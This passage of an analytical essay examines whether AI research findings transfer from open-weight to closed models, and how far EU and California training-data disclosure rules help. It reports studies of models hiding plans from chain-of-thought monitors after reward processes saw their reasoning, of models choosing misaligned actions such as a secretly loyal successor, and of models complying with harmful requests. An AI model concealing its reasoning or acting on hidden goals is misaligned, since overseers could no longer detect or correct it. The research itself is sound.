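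| It usually answers the training questions correctly | Its accuracy on those questions | Yes |
| It has had task-focused data late in its training | Which data, how much and when | Only if the developer discloses it |

The OLMo experiments used synthetic problems, so memorised test questions are an unlikely cause of those gains. Qwen's failure on generated arithmetic, however, suggests that overlap does matter for Qwen. More than one row may contribute, in different proportions in different models, so the problem may not resemble the invented example in which overlap served as the weight. An analyst who measured only overlap would not rule out the other paths.

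Published training data would make it much easier to tell these explanations apart. OLMo's mid-training mixture is public, so researchers can check whether it contains problems like the ones Mao and colleagues generated. If it does, practice on similar problems might explain the gains without any broader change in the model. Nobody outside Alibaba can make the same check for Qwen, so Wu and colleagues had to infer the leak from the model's completions.

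For a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra, the most useful evidence may be what its developer says about later training. Shao and colleagues also tested models that had already been through reinforcement learning, and almost no reward improved them much. Astra has been through reinforcement learning too, so outsiders have some reason to doubt that random rewards would help it, though the tested models were probably much smaller.

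### Wrong rewards and gullible judges

Real training rewards contain mistakes too, and models differ in how well they tolerate them. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of faulty rewards. Several of these studies rely on a simple formula for errors that occur at random. If a checker wrongly accepts a share a of the incorrect answers and wrongly rejects a share b of the correct ones, the useful part of the reward shrinks by the factor

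J = 1 − a − b

Learning should slow down as J falls, stop at zero and go into reverse below it. Experiments on code generation agreed with this prediction.

In a study by Lv, Qwen2.5-7B did better than the formula might suggest. With the rewards reversed for 40 per cent of the questions, J is 0.2, yet the model reached 72.02 per cent on MATH-500, against 75.85 per cent with clean rewards. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when only 30 per cent were reversed, although J was then 0.4 and the formula predicts only slower learning. The formula includes only the error rates, so it can't account for whatever makes Llama more fragile. Qwen's apparent tolerance may also be partly due to memorisation. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B could complete 21.2 per cent of the MATH-500 questions when given the first 60 per cent of each question's text, far more than Llama could.

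Another result in the survey held for both open-weight and closed models, but the effect was much smaller in the closed ones. Developers often use one language model to judge another's answers. Zhao and colleagues gave such judges responses that contained no answer, only a single symbol or a stock opening such as "Thought Process:". Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6 per cent of these empty responses on average and Qwen2.5-72B 66.8 per cent, while OpenAI's GPT-4o accepted 14.6 per cent and its o1 model 6.0 per cent. An outsider who had tested only the two open-weight judges could have correctly warned that OpenAI's models might have the same weakness, but would have greatly overestimated it. Model size does not obviously explain the difference, since larger judges were not reliably harder to fool.

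### Harmful requests to open and closed models

Bugaud (2026) made a broader comparison of this kind in *Unpredictable Safety*. He wrote 20 scenarios in each of seven areas of wrongdoing, from human trafficking to the design of surveillance systems. Each scenario had two versions, one asking the model to identify the harm and one asking it to help commit it. Five open-weight models with between 12 and 70 billion parameters answered every version three times, giving 4,200 responses. A model counted as complying if Google's Gemma 3 judged that its answer to the second version gave substantial harmful guidance.

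Bugaud then gave the same scenarios to GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2 and three Claude models, and scored 4,163 responses. The table shows the average percentage of requests for harmful help that each group complied with.

| Area | Five open-weight models | Five closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | 85.7 | 9.4 |
| Scientific fraud | 69.7 | 16.4 |
| Labour exploitation | 49.7 | 3.7 |
| Elections | 25.0 | 0.0 |
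| Environmental crime | 24.7 | 3.7 |
| Corruption | 21.7 | 0.0 |
| Human trafficking | 14.7 | 0.0 |

Surveillance and scientific fraud were the areas where both groups of models complied most often. If the order of the areas were random, the same two would come out on top one time in 21. Bugaud describes the pattern in the closed models as weaker but identical in shape, but his figures don't support a claim that strong. The top two areas changed places, and the order of the lower areas is mostly a tie because compliance was zero in 25 of the 35 combinations of closed model and area. The swap comes from GPT-5.2, for which some estimates rest on as few as four scenarios because filters rejected many of the requests. Without that model, surveillance is again slightly ahead.

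The drop in compliance from open-weight to closed models also varied by area. The closed models' compliance was about a quarter of the open-weight models' for scientific fraud, a ninth for surveillance and a thirteenth for labour exploitation, so no single ratio would have predicted the closed models' results from the open-weight ones. Average compliance across all areas ranged from 16.0 per cent for Llama 3.3 to 57.4 per cent for Mistral Nemo among the open-weight models, while the highest average for a closed model was 12.6 per cent. A prediction that the closed models would fall within the open-weight range would have been wrong for all five.

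The cause of the drop is unknown, partly because Bugaud reached the closed models through GitHub's Copilot command-line tool, which may add its own instructions and filters. He argues that the product's safeguards can only reduce compliance, so his figures would be a lower limit for the models themselves. This is plausible for filters, but hidden instructions could change a model's answers in either direction. The open-weight models had no such instructions, but Bugaud ran them in a compressed 4-bit form that may have affected their refusals.

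The study is a preprint by a single author, and no human checked the scores. Gemma 3, one of the judges, was also one of the models tested. Llama 3.3 re-scored 140 of the open-weight responses and agreed with Gemma 3 on compliance for about 95 per cent of them, but both judges could have made the same errors.

Bugaud noticed afterwards that models refused more often in areas with dedicated criminal laws and enforcement agencies. If this is because public text plainly treats these acts as crimes, any model that learned from the web might show a similar order of refusal rates across areas, whatever its developer did later. He lists other explanations that fit equally well, including the wording of the requests and the sensitivity of the judge. All ten models faced the same wording and judge, so part of the agreement between the two groups could come from the test.

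### From several models to one more

For the gullible judges and the harmful requests, the direction of the effect carried over between models even when its size did not. Random rewards, however, helped Qwen and harmed some Llama models. Correct rewards were much more dependable and raised scores in several families, though the average gain within OLMo's own development ranged from 0.4 to 79.5 points. A plausible reason is that correct rewards supply new information, whereas random rewards can only bring out what a model already contains. If so, the direction of an effect is safer to generalise to other models when the intervention itself provides what the model needs.

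The number of models in a study can give a false sense of security. Suppose a method works on all ten models that a team tries, and that these are independent random draws from a population that includes the target. The largest share of the population on which the method could still fail, at 95 per cent confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 0.26

If the ten models come from three families and models in the same family always behave alike, the team has only three independent results, and the limit rises to 0.63. *Spurious Rewards* covers ten models from three families and finds that models in the same family behave alike, which suggests that 0.63 is the more accurate figure for such a sample. Both figures are too optimistic for a closed model, because it is not a random draw from the downloadable models.

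Testing varied models therefore matters more than testing many, and the models need to differ in the factor that the effect depends on. Ten versions of Qwen may differ in size and fine-tuning but share most of their pretraining data. A method that depends on test questions leaked into that data would work on all ten and fail on Llama. The OLMo checkpoints differ in the amount and kind of training but share an architecture, so testing on them can't show whether a different architecture would change the result.

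Researchers often don't know in advance which training ingredient matters, and outsiders may be unable to check whether the tested models differ in it. Researchers can still make hidden differences easier to notice by testing methods on diverse model families and including random rewards as a control, as the conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends. If a new method beats correct rewards on Qwen but random rewards do nearly as well as the new method, the gain probably depends on something peculiar to Qwen.

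The published cases can't show how often findings carry over between models. A result that surprisingly fails on Llama makes a better paper than one that holds everywhere, and this would make failures look more common than they are. But researchers also tend to start with the model on which their method works best and may never try it on another, which would hide failures. The comparisons that include closed models all concern behaviour that outsiders could observe directly. The experiments on training used only models with downloadable weights, so nobody has checked the predictions for a closed model.

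## Whether the developers know which differences matter

An OpenAI employee can probably look up how much code went into GPT-6 Astra's pretraining data, but an outsider cannot. Even so, the company's records may not show whether that amount of code changes how Astra responds to a later training method. An outsider who wants to use the employee's information also needs a reason to believe it.

Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, uses an equation that separates the amount of an ingredient from its relevance:

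Y = c + bX + gWX + v

Suppose a training method raises a model's test score by b + gW points, where W is the percentage of code in the pretraining data, b is the gain with no code, and g is the extra gain for each percentage point of code. In a source model with 30 per cent code, let b be 2 and g be 0.2 (invented figures), so the method adds 2 + 0.2 × 30 = 8 points. With the same b and g, it would add 4 points in a target model with 10 per cent code. But if the target is much larger, the amount of code might make no difference to the method's effect. In that case g would be 0 and the gain would be 2 points. A developer's employee who knows W exactly still can't tell which prediction is right.

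Measuring g takes at least four training runs, one with and one without the method at each of two levels of code. These runs are still needed when the recipe is public. OLMo 2's recipe is public, for example, but the researchers who trained its checkpoints with random rewards have not established which ingredient made some of them improve.

### The extrapolator's circle

If a developer made all four versions of the target itself, the results would show what the method does there, and nobody would need the source experiment. The knowledge of the target that would justify an extrapolation may be enough to answer the question without extrapolating, a problem philosophers call the extrapolator's circle. Khosrowi credits the idea to Hugh LaFollette and Niall Shanks (1996) and to Daniel Steel's book *Across the Boundaries* (2008). Trott's review of the book, *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*,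 quotes Steel on how critics of animal experiments use the argument. These critics say that to show rats are a good model for humans, scientists would have to know in detail how a substance acts in humans, and then they would not need the rats.

Pearl and Bareinboim assume that researchers already know which mechanisms are shared, so their theory doesn't provide a way out of the circle. One way to avoid it is what Steel calls simple induction, which assumes that a finding carries over unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. A researcher who experiments on Llama and reports a finding about "AI models" is using simple induction. Trott objects that this makes extrapolation easiest to justify where researchers know least, because they are then aware of the fewest differences. In a selection diagram, ignorance makes extrapolation harder to justify, because each mechanism that might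 differ gets a node.

Steel's own solution is comparative process tracing. Researchers work out the steps by which a cause produces its effect in the source, then compare only the steps where a difference is likely and would matter. His main example is aflatoxin, a mould poison that caused liver cancer in rats but not in mice. People exposed to it also had more liver cancer, but many of them had hepatitis B, which causes the same disease. A trial on people would have been unethical, so biologists compared how the three species process the poison. The first phase was similar in all three, but in the second, only mice made the poison harmless very effectively. Human cells in the laboratory also resembled rat cells more than mouse cells in how the poison damaged their DNA, so rats were the better model.

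Researchers can compare even fewer steps if every effect of the poison has to pass through one late step. If exposure changes that step in humans as it does in rats, any differences at earlier steps have not stopped the effect. This shows that the poison can cause cancer in humans, but not how often it does. Khosrowi notes that another philosopher, Julian Reiss, has questioned whether even the aflatoxin research escaped the circle.

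Khosrowi's main criticism is that the method suits questions about the past better than predictions. People had already eaten aflatoxin, so it had left traces that scientists could look for. He contrasts this with a plan to give out free mosquito nets in a region that has never had them. The nets reduce malaria only if people hang them up properly, and in some places people have used them for fishing. Data from the region can't show what its residents would do with nets, because nobody there has one. Handing some out to learn this would mean running the experiment that extrapolation was supposed to replace.

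Both kinds of question come up with closed models. "Has junk text made ChatGPT worse at reasoning?" is about the past. If junk text harms a model by making it skip its reasoning, an outsider could look for this in ChatGPT's answers, provided the product displays the reasoning. This would be weaker evidence than the biologists had, because they could compare people with different exposures, while the outsider has only one ChatGPT, trained on an unknown amount of junk. "Would random rewards improve Astra?" calls for a prediction about training that may never have happened, so there may be no traces to find.

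The biologists could also study human cells separately from a human being. Outsiders cannot experiment on a part of a closed model in this way, though its developer can. Khosrowi suggests two ways of learning about a target without running the whole experiment there. Researchers can test parts of the process in isolation, for example by catching mosquitoes in the region and checking that the insecticide on mosquito nets kills them. They can also ask people with local knowledge what they would do with a net. For a closed model, the people with local knowledge are the developer's staff. Outsiders can come closest to testing a part in isolation by training small models that differ in one ingredient and seeing whether it matters.

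### Training models that differ in one ingredient

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 language models to find out how well small experiments predict which data will work best for a larger model. The project came from the Allen Institute for AI, the non-profit behind OLMo. The team combined 25 data recipes with 14 model sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random starts. Some recipes differ in a single ingredient. For example, one recipe uses all of a large collection, another leaves out its code and another leaves out its Reddit posts.

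The 25 recipes form 300 pairs. For each pair, the team checked whether the recipe that did better in a small model also did better at 1 billion parameters, on an average of ten multiple-choice tests. Results from models with 150 million parameters predicted the better recipe for about 80 per cent of pairs and were wrong for the other 60 or so. Training a model of that size takes roughly a fortieth of the computing power needed for the larger one. Eight methods that extrapolated a trend from several sizes were no more accurate for the same amount of computing.

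Some of the mistakes were due to chance, since scores at 1 billion parameters could vary between random starts with a standard deviation of up to 2 points. Others may have come from crossovers, in which one recipe leads in small models and another overtakes it in larger ones, so the same change to the data helps at one scale and hurts at another. The team often saw the trends cross but found it difficult to tell real crossovers from noise. Very small models could predict results on an easy set of science questions, but on two mathematics tests small models did little better than a coin toss at predicting which recipe would give the higher accuracy.

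These experiments also show why developers may not know which parts of their recipes matter. Magnusson and colleagues point out that after comparing datasets on small models, developers usually check the result by training one large model on the best dataset and seeing whether it performs well. They never find out how the other datasets would have done at that size. A company can therefore have a complete record of its recipe and a very good model without knowing whether any particular part of the recipe helped.

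In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on text about AI systems that deceive people or seek power makes models more likely to act that way. The web contains a great deal of such text. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary web text plus synthetic documents, making up about 1 per cent of the total, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

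Each test question described a situation and offered two possible actions. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The synthetic documents covered scenarios like those in the questions based on articles, but the team wrote none for the questions based on textbooks. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model chose the misaligned action before any fine-tuning.

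| Text about AI in the training data | Questions based on articles | Questions based on textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 | 40 |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9 | 6 |

The team trained each version only once, so the figures don't show how much the results would vary with a different random start. The error bars cover only variation in prompt wording and in the order of the two answers. The drop from 45 to 9 per cent is probably too large to be chance, especially since a similar drop appeared on questions with no matching documents. The rise from 45 to 51 is much less certain, and no similar rise appeared on the textbook questions.

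All four models then went through the same later training, which used the published data and closely followed the methods of OLMo 3. Because the recipe was open, the team could change the part they wanted to study and reuse the rest. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model whose training included text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the one trained on ordinary web text.

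After this stage, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AI had become less likely to choose the misaligned action than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to correct. When they added such documents only near the end of base training, the increase in misaligned choices lasted. An outsider who knew that a closed model had been trained on many stories about dangerous AI therefore could not predict even the direction of the effect without knowing when the stories were added and what training followed.

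Outsiders can use experiments like these to learn which ingredients matter for a given behaviour and which facts to ask developers for, but not how much of an ingredient a closed model had. Each of the 6.9-billion-parameter models took about 20,000 hours on Nvidia H100 processors, and *DataDecide* took about 820,000 in total. Tice and colleagues describe their models as orders of magnitude smaller than the largest commercial ones. They also left out reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and training aimed at reasoning, both now common at the leading companies. Their results are good evidence that text about AI can affect a model's behaviour, but they don't show how large the effect would be in Astra or Claude.

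### When the reward process sees the reasoning

Developers and researchers often read a model's chain of thought for signs that it plans to cheat or deceive. This works best if the reward process, the program or model that scores answers during reinforcement learning, has no access to the chain of thought. A reward process with access may give a lower score when the reasoning contains something alarming. The model can then learn to leave out the alarming passage and still carry out the plan.

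Suppose researchers find that reading the chain of thought catches most cheating by an open-weight model whose rewards depended only on its answers. Before they apply this finding to a closed model, they need to know whether that model's rewards also depended on its reasoning. If so, they should place a selection node at the mechanism that turns the model's plans into written reasoning. Outsiders can't tell by reading the closed model's reasoning, because a model with no bad plans and a model that has learned not to write them down may produce the same text.

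*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, describes three cases in which the reward process had access to Claude's reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT). In the largest, according to Redwood, Anthropic reported in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview that a technical error had exposed the reasoning in about 8 per cent of training episodes. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed fewer than 0.01 per cent of the samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. The Opus 4 case seems to have happened because Anthropic had not made clear whether it wanted to keep the reasoning away from the reward process.

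The large error went unnoticed for a long time, during which Anthropic's staff were wrong about their own training recipe. An employee who drew a selection diagram from the intended training process could have omitted a node that belonged there. Redwood Research thinks that inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward process would probably have revealed the problem. With 8 per cent of inputs affected, the chance of finding at least one among 100 is 99.98 per cent. The same check would have had only about a 1 per cent chance of catching the earlier error, which had a rate of 0.01 per cent.

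Knowing about the exposure isn't enough to tell how much it changed the models. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt guesses that Claude models put less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's do, but that these accidents are not the main reason. Claude sometimes reasons in its answer, which is supposed to be graded, so rewarding answers may also change how it reasons. He also expects this kind of training to affect mostly the reasoning that a model doesn't need to write down. If he is right, findings about monitoring would carry over between models better on hard problems, where the model has to write out its steps, than on easy ones.

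In the same article, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of the reward process. OpenAI then built a system to detect when reasoning had been graded by accident, scanned its past training runs and found some cases. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines OpenAI's report on them. The affected scoring model had judged 1.5 per cent of the training episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

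OpenAI concluded that the errors had probably done little harm. Its staff compared scores from judges that could see the reasoning with scores from judges that could not, and found no measurable difference. They also tracked how easily a monitor could detect misbehaviour from the models' reasoning, and this stayed fairly constant during the affected training. For GPT-5.4 Instant, they repeated the training and again found no effect on this measure. This experiment changed only one part of a commercial model's training, and nobody outside the company could have run it. They did not repeat the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking, so they had to rely on the other tests and on separate experiments.

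The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI and said the evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern he would otherwise have had. But the tests could have missed a rare and important change. Suppose the model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1 per cent of the affected episodes, and the judge lowered its score only in those cases. This would happen in 1.5 of every 100,000 episodes (the review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake). The average scores would barely change, but over a very long training run the model might still learn to stop mentioning the goal. The reviewer put the chance that training had suppressed evidence of this kind at about 3 per cent.

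To judge this risk, he needed to know how much reinforcement learning the model had gone through. OpenAI's staff knew but treated the amount as commercially sensitive. He thought that even if only a tiny fraction of the training had penalised such passages, that fraction might exceed the total used in almost all published research on how quickly reasoning becomes unreliable. OpenAI's experiments partly answered this concern. All but one exposed more samples than the training of any released model had, yet the properties they measured did not change much. He accepted this result for those properties but noted that mentions of bad intentions might respond differently.

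The reviewer warns that the effects could also outlast the affected models, because later models trained on their outputs may learn to leave out the same things. GPT-5.4 supplied some of Astra's synthetic data, so an outsider would have to know which version OpenAI used and whether the data included GPT-5.4's reasoning.

### Relying on a developer's word

The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that a person can have good reason to believe something they cannot check if they have good reason to think someone else has the evidence. Scientists often depend on one another like this, and in a large physics experiment there may be no one on the team who can check all of the work. An outsider who accepts OpenAI's account of its training is in a similar position, as are many OpenAI employees, who have to rely on colleagues to tell them what happened in other parts of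 the company.

This internal dependence can mislead even honest people. Redwood Research speculates that the error at Anthropic arose because many groups built training tasks separately and nobody was responsible for checking that all of them kept the reasoning hidden from the reward process. An employee might truthfully describe what their own group did, or what the company intended, and still be wrong about the model. A company's claim that its reward process has no access to the reasoning is therefore more convincing if the company has searched its training records than if it only has a policy against such access.

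Developers also have an interest in the public believing that encouraging safety results from other models apply to their own, and that alarming ones do not. Khosrowi raises the same concern about asking people how a policy would work in their community, since they may be overconfident or have a motive to misreport. He recommends comparing several sources and asking people about others' behaviour instead of their own. The second is hard to do with AI companies, because rivals don't usually know each other's training recipes. Brundage, who works on auditing AI companies, and many co-authors (2026) write that outsiders "lack reliable ways to judge" whether leading developers' safety and security claims are accurate.

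The admissions about exposed reasoning are more credible than most company statements because they made both developers look careless. They may have harmed Anthropic less than it seems, since Redwood notes that the company's case for the safety of Mythos Preview did not depend much on readable reasoning. Outsiders also cannot tell how many similar problems remain unpublished. A developer that has reported no such error may have avoided it, never looked for it or decided not to disclose it.

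The reviewer's judgement of OpenAI's report depended on how he treated the details the company had left out. The report looked very reasonable if he assumed that those details supported OpenAI's conclusion, and somewhat weaker if he ignored every claim for which OpenAI had given no evidence. If he assumed that the company had chosen what to publish to reassure readers, he found the report "absolutely not convincing".

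In a selection diagram, an outsider who trusts OpenAI can remove the node at the written reasoning for GPT-5.4 Instant, at least for effects large enough to show up in the company's tests, while an outsider who doesn't has to keep it. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, some doubt remains even with full trust, because OpenAI did not repeat that model's training without the error and so may not know whether the error had an effect.

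## Disclosure rules and how much they reveal

The European Union and California both require AI developers to publish information about their training data. Legislators wrote these rules mainly to help people find out whether a company had trained a model on their work or personal details. A researcher who wants to apply a finding about one model to another needs other facts, such as the proportion of each type of data and what the developer rewarded during training. The public documents contain very few of these facts.

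### The European training summary

The EU's AI Act covers "general-purpose AI models", which include the language models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Article 53(1)(d) requires developers of these models to publish a summary of the content used for training. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form, in which developers tick boxes and write short descriptions under three headings: general information about the model, the sources of the data, and the steps taken to respect copyright and remove illegal content. The summary must cover every stage of training, and developers of open-weight models must publish one too.

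The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, and a developer has to publish by the time it puts a model on the EU market. Developers have until 2 August 2027 for models that were on the market before the duty took effect. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that, for those models, they may leave gaps if they explain why they cannot recover the information. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gained the power to enforce the rules on 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

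One of the Commission's reasons for the summary is to help academics judge a model's limitations. The Commission also promises to protect "the precise manner in which providers curate the data and train their models". That phrase nearly defines the training recipe, so the template omits most of what an analyst needs for a selection diagram.

### What regulators and business customers can see

Developers must also keep technical documentation, which the AI Office can request, and give some information to companies that build products on the model. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a form that covers both duties. The table compares the form with the public summary. The word counts are the lengths the code recommends.

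| Information | The public | Business customers | AI Office, on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model it was built on, if any | Name | Name | Name |
| Architecture | Nothing | About 20 words | About 20 words, plus 100 on the design |
| Number of parameters | Nothing | A range | Two significant figures |
| Amount of training data | One of three bands | Nothing | Two significant figures |
| Training stages and objectives | Nothing | Nothing | About 400 words |
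| How the developer cleaned and processed the data | Only copyright and illegal content | About 300 words | About 300 words, plus 300 on selection |
| Computing power used for training | Nothing | Nothing | Two significant figures |
| Proportions of the data mixture | Nothing | Nothing | No field |
| Train-test overlap | Nothing | Nothing | No field |

A start-up that builds a tax adviser on a closed model can therefore learn roughly how many parameters the model has, but a university researcher studying the same model cannot. The start-up may not learn much about the architecture, because the form's sample answer is "a transformer architecture", which describes nearly every large language model.

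An official with a completed form could draw a better selection diagram than any outsider, since the form covers the stages of training and what the developer optimised for at each one. The official still couldn't do the calculation for the invented test, where the weights came from overlap. The AI Office can demand further information, but only if it is necessary for its tasks under the Act.

### California's data law and the case against it

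California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. A developer must post a "high-level summary" of the datasets behind any generative AI system it has offered to the public since January 2022. A legal briefing on Mondaq lists the twelve categories of information that the summary has to cover:

- who supplied or owns the datasets, and whether the developer bought or licensed them
- how many data points they contain (a general range is enough) and of what types
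- whether they include material under copyright, trademark or patent, personal information, or aggregate consumer information
- how they serve the purpose of the system, and how and why the developer cleaned or modified them
- when the developer collected the data and first used them
- whether the developer used synthetic data

Two of these categories go further than the European template. A developer's description of how it cleaned its data could include quality filtering, which affects how much junk text remained in the training data. The date of first use could show which datasets came late in training, and timing changed the results in both the experiments with OLMo and those with stories about AI. Either fact would help only if the developer gave it for each dataset separately. OpenAI and Anthropic have posted documents that address all twelve categories, but neither company names any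 dataset in them. The statute doesn't specify how detailed a high-level summary must be.

Elon Musk's company xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, sued California over the law on 29 December 2025. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* describes three arguments: that the law breaches the First Amendment by forcing the company to speak, destroys property in the form of trade secrets, and is too vague. On 5 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. According to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*, he accepted that training datasets could be trade secrets but found that xAI had argued in generalities and had not shown how its datasets differed from its competitors'. He did not decide whether the law is constitutional. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) reports that the Ninth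 Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026 and had published no decision by 28 November.

The appeal matters beyond AB 2013 because the judges must decide how strictly to review laws that compel companies to disclose facts. Under the strictest standard, nearly any disclosure law could be at risk. California argues that the information helps consumers decide what to buy. That is a weak reason to make companies publish the numerical settings of a training run, which only specialists could use, but a better one for train-test overlap, because customers comparing advertised test scores need to know whether the questions were in the models' training data.

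California's SB 53, which took effect on the same day as AB 2013, could also be affected. It requires developers of the largest models to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and, with each new model, a report on matters such as its intended uses and the results of risk assessments. It does not require them to describe their datasets or training methods, so a company could comply in full without helping an outsider remove any selection node for training.

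### Compliance before and after enforcement began

For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched company websites, model pages and technical reports for the required summaries of training content in January 2026, more than five months after the European duty took effect. They found none from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four from smaller developers, and a similar document from Microsoft that was not labelled as one. Mozilla funded the study and employs Gahntz.

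The team divided the template into 242 items and gave each one full, half or no credit, with more weight for the items they considered important. The letter grades are based on the resulting percentages.

| Model (developer) | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | A (92.9) | A+ (97.1) |
| Bielik v3 (SpeakLeash) | B+ (88.0) | C+ (71.1) |
| Bria 3.2 (Bria AI) | B+ (87.0) | A (94.7) |
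| SmolLM3 (Hugging Face) | B+ (82.5) | B+ (86.0) |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | D (33.3) | F (24.5) |

*How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) treats every document except Microsoft's as passing. The grades mostly measure how well a developer completed the template, so a document can get a good grade without revealing much about the training recipe. Bria reported that it trained only on licensed data, for which a developer has to state only that it has licences and whether they cover text, images, video or audio. Bria received 100 per cent for its section on private data, though an outsider would learn almost nothing from it about what the model was trained on.

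The leading developers published summaries later in 2026, including OpenAI's for GPT-6 Astra and Google's for the Gemini 3 Pro family. In March, Blankvoort and colleagues had suspected that large companies were using the year without enforcement to reveal as little as possible. The timing is consistent with their suspicion, but the companies may also have needed time to work out what to write. Google and OpenAI had told Euractiv in January that they were still studying the requirements.

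The Commission used its new powers to send its first formal requests for information in the last week of August 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026) reported the requests on 26 August, after an interview with the technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen. Another legal briefing on Mondaq dates them to 29 August, a Saturday. That may be the day they were announced, because Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) mentions that Virkkunen posted about them on LinkedIn that weekend.

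Some of the requests concerned the safety and security of advanced models, and others concerned copyright and training summaries. Euractiv and Mondaq report that more than 30 companies received the copyright requests. A Commission spokesman, quoted in TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*, gave "more than 30" as the total for both subjects, so the Commission may have asked fewer than 30 companies about summaries. It has not named the companies.

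On 11 October the Commission was still reviewing the replies, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), which noted that a request does not establish a breach of the law. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported on 24 November that the Commission had later put more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, but these were about safety incidents. The same issue describes an open letter urging the EU to follow its requests with model evaluations, fines and removal from the market. None of these reports mentions a penalty for a missing or inadequate summary.

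### The template field by field

Suppose a researcher has run an experiment on a fully open model, whose recipe is public, and wants to transport the result to a closed model. Suppose also that the closed model's developer has honestly completed every mandatory field of the European template. The table shows which selection nodes the researcher could then remove.

| Field | What the developer has to provide | Nodes the researcher can remove |
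|---|---|---|
| Parent model | The name of any model on the EU market that it modified | Those for pretraining, and usually architecture, if the parent is the source model |
| Amount of data | One of three bands for each medium | None |
| Types of content and languages | A general description | None |
| Latest date of collection | Month and year | The one for train-test overlap, if the test is newer than both models' data |
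| Large public datasets | Names and links | None |
| Licensed and private datasets | Yes or no, the medium, and names that are already public | None |
| Crawled websites | The crawler, the period, the types of site and the largest domains | None |
| Data from users | Yes or no, and the products that supplied it | None |
| Synthetic data | The models that generated it | None |
| Other data, such as human feedback | A description | None |
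| Copyright and illegal content | The measures taken | None |

Only two fields can remove a node, and the more powerful one, the parent model, rarely applies. It helps researchers who experiment on an open-weight model that a developer has fine-tuned to make a closed product. It removes no nodes for a flagship such as Astra, which OpenAI says has no parent.

Most of the other fields can show that an ingredient is present but not how much of it the developer used. The middle band for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, a 10,000-fold range. Developers have to name a public dataset if it makes up more than 3 per cent of their public data for that medium. A named dataset could make up 4 per cent of that data or 90, and the developer doesn't have to publish how much of the total came from public datasets. A file of leaked test questions would be far too small to reach the threshold.

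In the invented example based on Khosrowi's equation, the training method would add 3 points to a model's score if 5 per cent of its pretraining data were code, and 12 points if 50 per cent were. Two developers with these proportions could truthfully submit the same summary. The European Commission also lets a company use a single summary for several models if the contents would be identical, so models that share a summary may not have had the same training data.

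The list of websites is more informative. A large company has to name the top 10 per cent of the domains it crawled, ranked by how much content it took from each. If a site for short social media posts is on the list, the developer probably collected many such posts, which would be relevant to the argument about junk text and ChatGPT. But filtering may have removed most of that text before training. Pages that came from Common Crawl belong in the field for public datasets, so their domains don't have to appear on the list. OpenAI's summary for Astra names no websites, though a developer may put the list in a separate file or explain how to obtain it.

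Developers do not have to publish the amount or subject of their synthetic data. Yet Tice and colleagues markedly changed a model's behaviour by including a small share of synthetic documents about well-behaved AI in its training data. A developer who did the same could complete the synthetic data field by ticking "yes" and "text" and naming the model that wrote the documents.

The template also merges all the stages of training, so a reader can't tell whether a dataset was used at the beginning or the end. The Commission expressly excludes from the field on illegal content any data selection intended to make a model more capable, such as filtering out junk. The template has no fields for architecture, rewards, training settings or train-test overlap. A developer who trains a released model further has to update the summary if the new data require it, at least every six months. Changing the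 reward without adding new data would not require an update, even if it altered the model's behaviour.

A researcher who finds a difference between the summary and the source model's recipe learns where to draw a selection node. But the summary's content descriptions are general, so a researcher can seldom conclude from them that something is absent. For example, the developer may have used social media data even if the summary does not mention it.

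### Facts that would help more

Four additions would do more for transport than further detail about sources:

- the train-test overlap for every test whose score the developer advertises
- the approximate share of code, mathematics, social media and synthetic text at each stage of training
- what earned a reward in reinforcement learning, and whether the reward process could see the model's reasoning
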